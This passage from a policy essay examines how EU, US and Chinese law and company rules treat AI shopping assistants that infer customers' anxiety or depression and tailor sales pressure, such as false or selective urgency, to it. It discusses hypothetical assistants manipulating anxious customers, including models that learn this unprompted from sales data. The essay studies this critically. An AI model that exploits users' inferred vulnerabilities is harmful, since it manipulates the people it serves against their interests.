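The AI Act also restricts emotion recognition, but the restriction is hard to apply to an assistant that detects anxiety from a customer's wording. The ban in Article 5(1)(f) applies only at work and in education, so it doesn't protect customers. The Act also defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data from technical analysis of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or gait.

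The European Commission says that inferring emotions from keystrokes involves biometric data, but inferring them from written text to define an article's style or tone does not. The ban would therefore cover an employer that judged its staff's mood by their typing speed, but apparently not one that judged it by how often they wrote "I".

The Court of Justice could reject this distinction, because Article 5(1)(f) refers only to inferring emotions and doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission adds the biometric condition to keep the ban consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. If the Court disagreed, the ban would protect workers and students who write to a chatbot, but still not shoppers.

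The ban on social scoring, Article 5(1)(c), expressly covers "inferred or predicted" personality characteristics. It applies when a system evaluates people over a period of time and the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in a context unrelated to the original data. It does not require significant harm. One chat about a coat is too brief to count, but a company would be more likely to fall under the ban if it scored people's anxiety from a year of conversations about their families, then used the score to give them worse terms in its shop. It is unclear whether an urgent sales message counts as unfavourable treatment.

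The July 2026 changes to the AI Act do not help the anxious customer. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that an amending regulation added two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026. Morais Leitão's *European Parliament approves Digital Omnibus package on AI* (2026) identifies their subjects as AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material. The regulation also postponed the rules for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The transparency duties in Article 50 remain largely unchanged, with 2 August 2026 as the main compliance date. They include making sure people know they are talking to an AI, but knowing this does not tell people that the AI is estimating their mood.

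### When a guess becomes health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whether or not anyone suffers harm. It defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, interests or behaviour. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that estimating the probability that someone would repay a loan was profiling. A shop's explicit estimate that a customer is 70% likely to be anxious should therefore count too, even if the shop deletes it a second later. It is less clear whether a model profiles someone when its internal calculations merely differ between anxious and calm writers.

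The GDPR allows profiling if the company has a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own, and is open about what it does. A company generally can't use health data without explicit consent or another specific exception. So the shop's legal position depends heavily on whether an inference that a customer is depressed counts as health data when the customer never mentioned their health.

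The leading judgment, case C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian law that required officials to declare their interests and provided for the declarations to be published online. Some declarations named a spouse or partner, which could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that such data counted as sensitive because a person could deduce sensitive information from it. In the 2024 Lindenapotheke case, it applied similar reasoning to online orders for pharmacy-only medicines, holding that they were health data even though the customer might have been buying for somebody else.

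In its 2023 judgment on Meta Platforms, the Court held that the protection of sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct. A note that a customer is "possibly depressed" would therefore probably be health data even if the customer is not depressed. "Anxious" is harder to classify because it can describe a disorder, a temperament or a passing worry.

This reasoning must have some limit. Use of "I" correlates with depression, so almost any email reveals a tiny amount about its writer's mental health, but treating every email as a medical record would be absurd. The clues in the cases decided so far, a partner's name and an order for medicine, were much more direct. A court could apply the rule only to companies that actually make the deduction, but in the Meta judgment the Court also said that the company's purpose was irrelevant, which makes that limit harder to defend.

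Article 15 lets customers demand a copy of their data, which should include any inferred trait the company has stored. Article 21 lets them object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including related profiling, and the company must then stop. Neither right helps much if customers don't suspect that they are being profiled. Customers also have a right against fully automated decisions, but it applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which a message about low stock is unlikely to have.

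The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR in a separate package, also called the Digital Omnibus. National governments agreed on their position in October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. They want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

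### Adverts on platforms and in politics

The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing minors adverts based on profiling, and from showing anyone adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health or political opinions. Platforms include social networks and online marketplaces, but usually not shops that sell only their own goods. The Act also prohibits platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users.

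The EU has gone further for political adverts. Its political advertising regulation allows online targeting with personal data only if the organisation collected the data from the person concerned and has their explicit consent. It bans profiling with sensitive data altogether. A party that wanted to target anxious voters with fearful messages would therefore need their explicit consent, and even that wouldn't be enough if the party inferred the anxiety as a health condition. These rules apply to adverts, though, and a chatbot's own opinion on a tax policy may not count as one.

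### Consumer law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law fits the coat shop's case better than the AI Act does, because it doesn't require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits practices that mislead or unduly pressure consumers into decisions they wouldn't otherwise make. Its blacklist includes falsely claiming that an offer lasts only a very short time in order to get an immediate decision. If the price doesn't go up at midnight, the message is illegal no matter who receives it, and nobody has to prove that the shop profiled the customer.

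A truthful warning sent only to anxious customers is a harder case. Under the directive, one sign of an aggressive practice is that the trader knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. A recent death in the family could qualify, but a tendency to worry probably couldn't. The trader must also be exploiting it knowingly, and a shop may not know what its model has inferred from a customer's pronouns.

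The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November 2026, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It isn't law yet. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through the articles, and several would affect the shop:

- Article 5(3) would update the test for vulnerable consumers. It would add grave misfortunes or circumstances to age and credulity, and replace "mental or physical infirmity" with disability.
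- Article 10 would ban every trader, not only platforms, from running online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. If a chatbot's replies count as part of the interface, this could reach the assistant.
- Article 12 would extend the Digital Services Act's limits on profiled adverts to other traders.
- Article 13 would ban harmful personalised prices, if based on profiling, for consumers whom the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors or vulnerable.

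The last condition has the odd effect of protecting careless profilers more than careful ones. If the assistant charged flagged customers more, and only 13 or even 22 in 100 of them were really depressed, the shop could truthfully say that it wasn't reasonably certain about any of them. The proposal also says that traders don't have to process more data to find out. This is a sensible privacy protection, since otherwise shops would have to investigate their customers' mental health.

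According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 contains no such ban. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, a German critique of the proposal, points out that advertisers could still sort people into categories such as compulsive shoppers or people who think of themselves as losers. He would ban tracking and profiling for advertising but allow adverts that match the page or app, such as sports gear in a fitness app.

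Critics mainly object that vulnerability is often temporary. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that exhaustion, money worries, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can infer these states and adapt. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from BEUC, Europe's main consumer federation, recommends redefining the "average consumer" so that the law recognises that anyone can be vulnerable online. This would cover customers who are only temporarily vulnerable, but it would also make it harder for shops to know in advance which of their ordinary sales messages are illegal.

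A joint letter published by DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology trade association, warned that new design requirements and longer blacklists would duplicate existing law and lead to conflicting interpretations. The objection has some merit, since a false countdown in a chat could already breach the directive, the ban on manipulative interfaces and perhaps the AI Act. But none of these rules may cover the truthful message to anxious customers.

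### The United States and China

The United States has no general federal law on profiling, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a small harm to many people can count as substantial. The million customers who each overspend by €20 would therefore have a better case under the American test than under the EU's AI Act. The shop would answer that customers can avoid the injury by not buying the coat. The FTC could reply that people can't guard against pressure when they don't know it is aimed at their anxiety.

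The California Consumer Privacy Act comes closest to naming the practice. It defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to build a profile of a consumer's characteristics, "psychological trends" and predispositions. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see such inferences even when the business generated them internally. A Californian could therefore demand to see a shop's note describing them as anxious and ask the shop to correct it, but the law doesn't generally forbid the shop to write such a note. Small businesses are mostly exempt.

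Washington State has a stricter rule for health data. Its My Health My Data Act covers information about mental health that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such data unless it is necessary for a product or service the consumer has requested. A clothing shop that inferred depression from a customer's messages would need to ask first, because it doesn't need that information to sell clothes. Consumers can sue over violations under the state's consumer protection law. As in Europe, the law might not cover a label such as "worrier", because it describes a temperament.

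State chatbot laws mostly cover companion chatbots, which are designed for an ongoing social relationship. California's law, in force since January 2026, exempts bots used only for customer service. It requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services, and New York has a similar requirement. Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots prohibits using what a person types to decide which adverts to show them or how to present the adverts. Applying this rule doesn't require deciding whether the person's words revealed a trait.

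In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like AI services. The rules would ban these services from using algorithmic manipulation or emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions, but would also require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to step in when someone shows extreme emotions. They cover AI that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with users, such as companion apps, so a plain shopping assistant might fall outside them.

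### Company rules and adverts in chats

A shop that builds its assistant on another company's model also has to follow that company's rules. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit using its services to manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or infer sensitive attributes about them. On paper, these policies cover the coat shop more fully than the AI Act does, because they don't require significant harm. But the shop's customers can't enforce OpenAI's contract. The policies also govern what the shop does on purpose, and don't by themselves stop the model from adapting unprompted.

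Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, covers the model's own behaviour. It says that Claude should not manipulate users against their interests even if an operator tells it to, and gives false urgency as an example. Falsely telling a customer that only two of an item are left would clearly violate this. If the claim were true but sent only to anxious customers, whether Claude refused would depend on whether it recognised the message as exploiting their emotions. The constitution guides Claude's training but doesn't guarantee that Claude will follow it.

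Google's advertising rules ban targeting people by personal hardships, including health conditions, financial trouble and the end of a relationship. Google's stated reason is that adverts shouldn't exploit people's difficulties. The ban is broader than the EU's list of vulnerabilities because it also covers divorce and bereavement. It limits which audiences an advertiser can choose, but not the wording an assistant uses on the advertiser's own website.

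Companies differ more in whether chats can influence adverts:

| Company | Policy, with the date it was announced or in effect |
|---|---|
| Meta | Uses conversations with Meta AI to personalise adverts in most countries since December 2025, excluding topics such as health, religion and politics |
| OpenAI | Announced adverts for some ChatGPT users in January 2026, matched to the conversation but kept away from topics such as health and politics, with no influence on answers |
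| Google | Told users of its Gemini app in 2025 that it didn't use their chats to show them adverts |
| Anthropic | Said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of adverts |

Excluding sensitive topics protects people from adverts based on what they talk about, but may do little to prevent adverts based on how they write. Someone who never mentions their health to Meta AI still uses "I", "but" and "not" when talking about hiking. A system that learned to choose adverts from people's clicks could use such words even if nobody had created a category for anxiety. There is no public evidence that Meta's or OpenAI's systems do this, but a rule about topics wouldn't prevent it.

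OpenAI keeps adverts separate from answers, but this addresses a different danger. When an advert is in a labelled box, the user can see who is trying to sell them something. The coat shop's assistant has no such box, because its advice is also its sales pitch.

### Banning the inference, the use or the harm

Legislators could forbid the shop from estimating customers' psychological traits, from choosing sales messages based on those traits, or from causing harm with those messages.

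| Ban on | Urgent message to anxious customers | Helpline number for a user in crisis | What a regulator has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Illegal | Illegal without an exception | That the company estimated the trait |
| Use in sales | Illegal | Legal | That the trait affected the message |
| Harm | Legal unless the harm is serious | Legal | That the message caused the harm |

A ban on inference applies at the earliest stage. If no one estimates the trait, there is no profile to leak, sell or get wrong, and no need to argue about how much a message influenced anyone. This matters most for sensitive traits, where people may object to the inference itself. Washington's consent requirement applies the same reasoning to health.

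A ban on inferring traits is hard to write because language models make inferences as part of understanding text. Chen and colleagues could read users' age and education from a model's internal calculations, although nobody had built a profiling feature. A law against such internal patterns would either ban language models or be ignored by regulators. A workable law would have to cover only explicit estimates, such as a stored label or a score that a shop requests, so it would miss a model that adapts to the user without being asked.

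A ban on inferring traits from writing style could also make chatbots less able to help users in crisis. A chatbot that notices a crisis can suggest a helpline, slow down or avoid giving dangerous information. Most of this doesn't require inferring traits from pronouns, since some users say outright that they are struggling, for example by writing "I can't go on". A law could let systems respond to what people state while forbidding them to infer the rest. But people in a crisis often don't say so, and their writing style might help identify them. Current signals are too weak to do this reliably, so the loss today would be modest, though it could grow if the methods improve.

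A law that bans certain uses of an inference, rather than the inference itself, can still let a company offer a helpline. If a program flags 100 customers as depressed and 13 of them are, showing all 100 a support number helps a few and mildly puzzles the rest. Pressing all 100 to buy before midnight gives nobody a comparable benefit. The estimate is equally inaccurate in both cases, and only the purpose makes the first acceptable. This is the best argument for regulating use, and Utah's advertising rule shows that a legislature can write such a law fairly simply.

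However, the line between purposes is easy to blur. A shop might say its assistant reassures anxious customers out of concern for them, when the reassurance also helps it sell coats. A company allowed to keep a record of distress for safety will be tempted to use it for marketing, so the law would have to separate the two uses. It would also have to establish who is responsible when the model learned a use from sales figures without anyone choosing it. The simplest answer is to hold the shop responsible for its assistant's actions, much as it would be for a salesperson's.

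A ban on harm interferes least with harmless personalisation. It lets a shop use a gentler tone with a nervous customer and saves the penalties for cases such as predatory loans. Its weakness is causation. Suppose 10% of a million customers buy a coat after a generic message, and tailoring by function words raises this to 10.07%. That is 700 extra sales among 100,700 buyers. If the messages drove nobody away, the chance that any particular buyer bought because of the tailoring is

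700 / 100,700 = 0.7%

No individual customer could win a case on those odds, and none has lost much. A regulator that added up all the sales might find that the shop gained €105,000, at €150 a coat, but it would still struggle to say which customers to compensate. The AI Act's requirement of significant harm therefore excludes most of what a profiling shop would plausibly do. A few customers who lose far more than the price of a coat would have a claim, but only if someone could identify them.

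For shopping, the best rule is a ban on using inferred distress or personality to pressure people into buying. It covers warnings that are true but selective, which a harm test misses, and it still allows a model to detect that a user is in trouble. For health and politics, where being labeled with a trait can itself do damage, there is a stronger case for requiring consent before anyone makes the inference.
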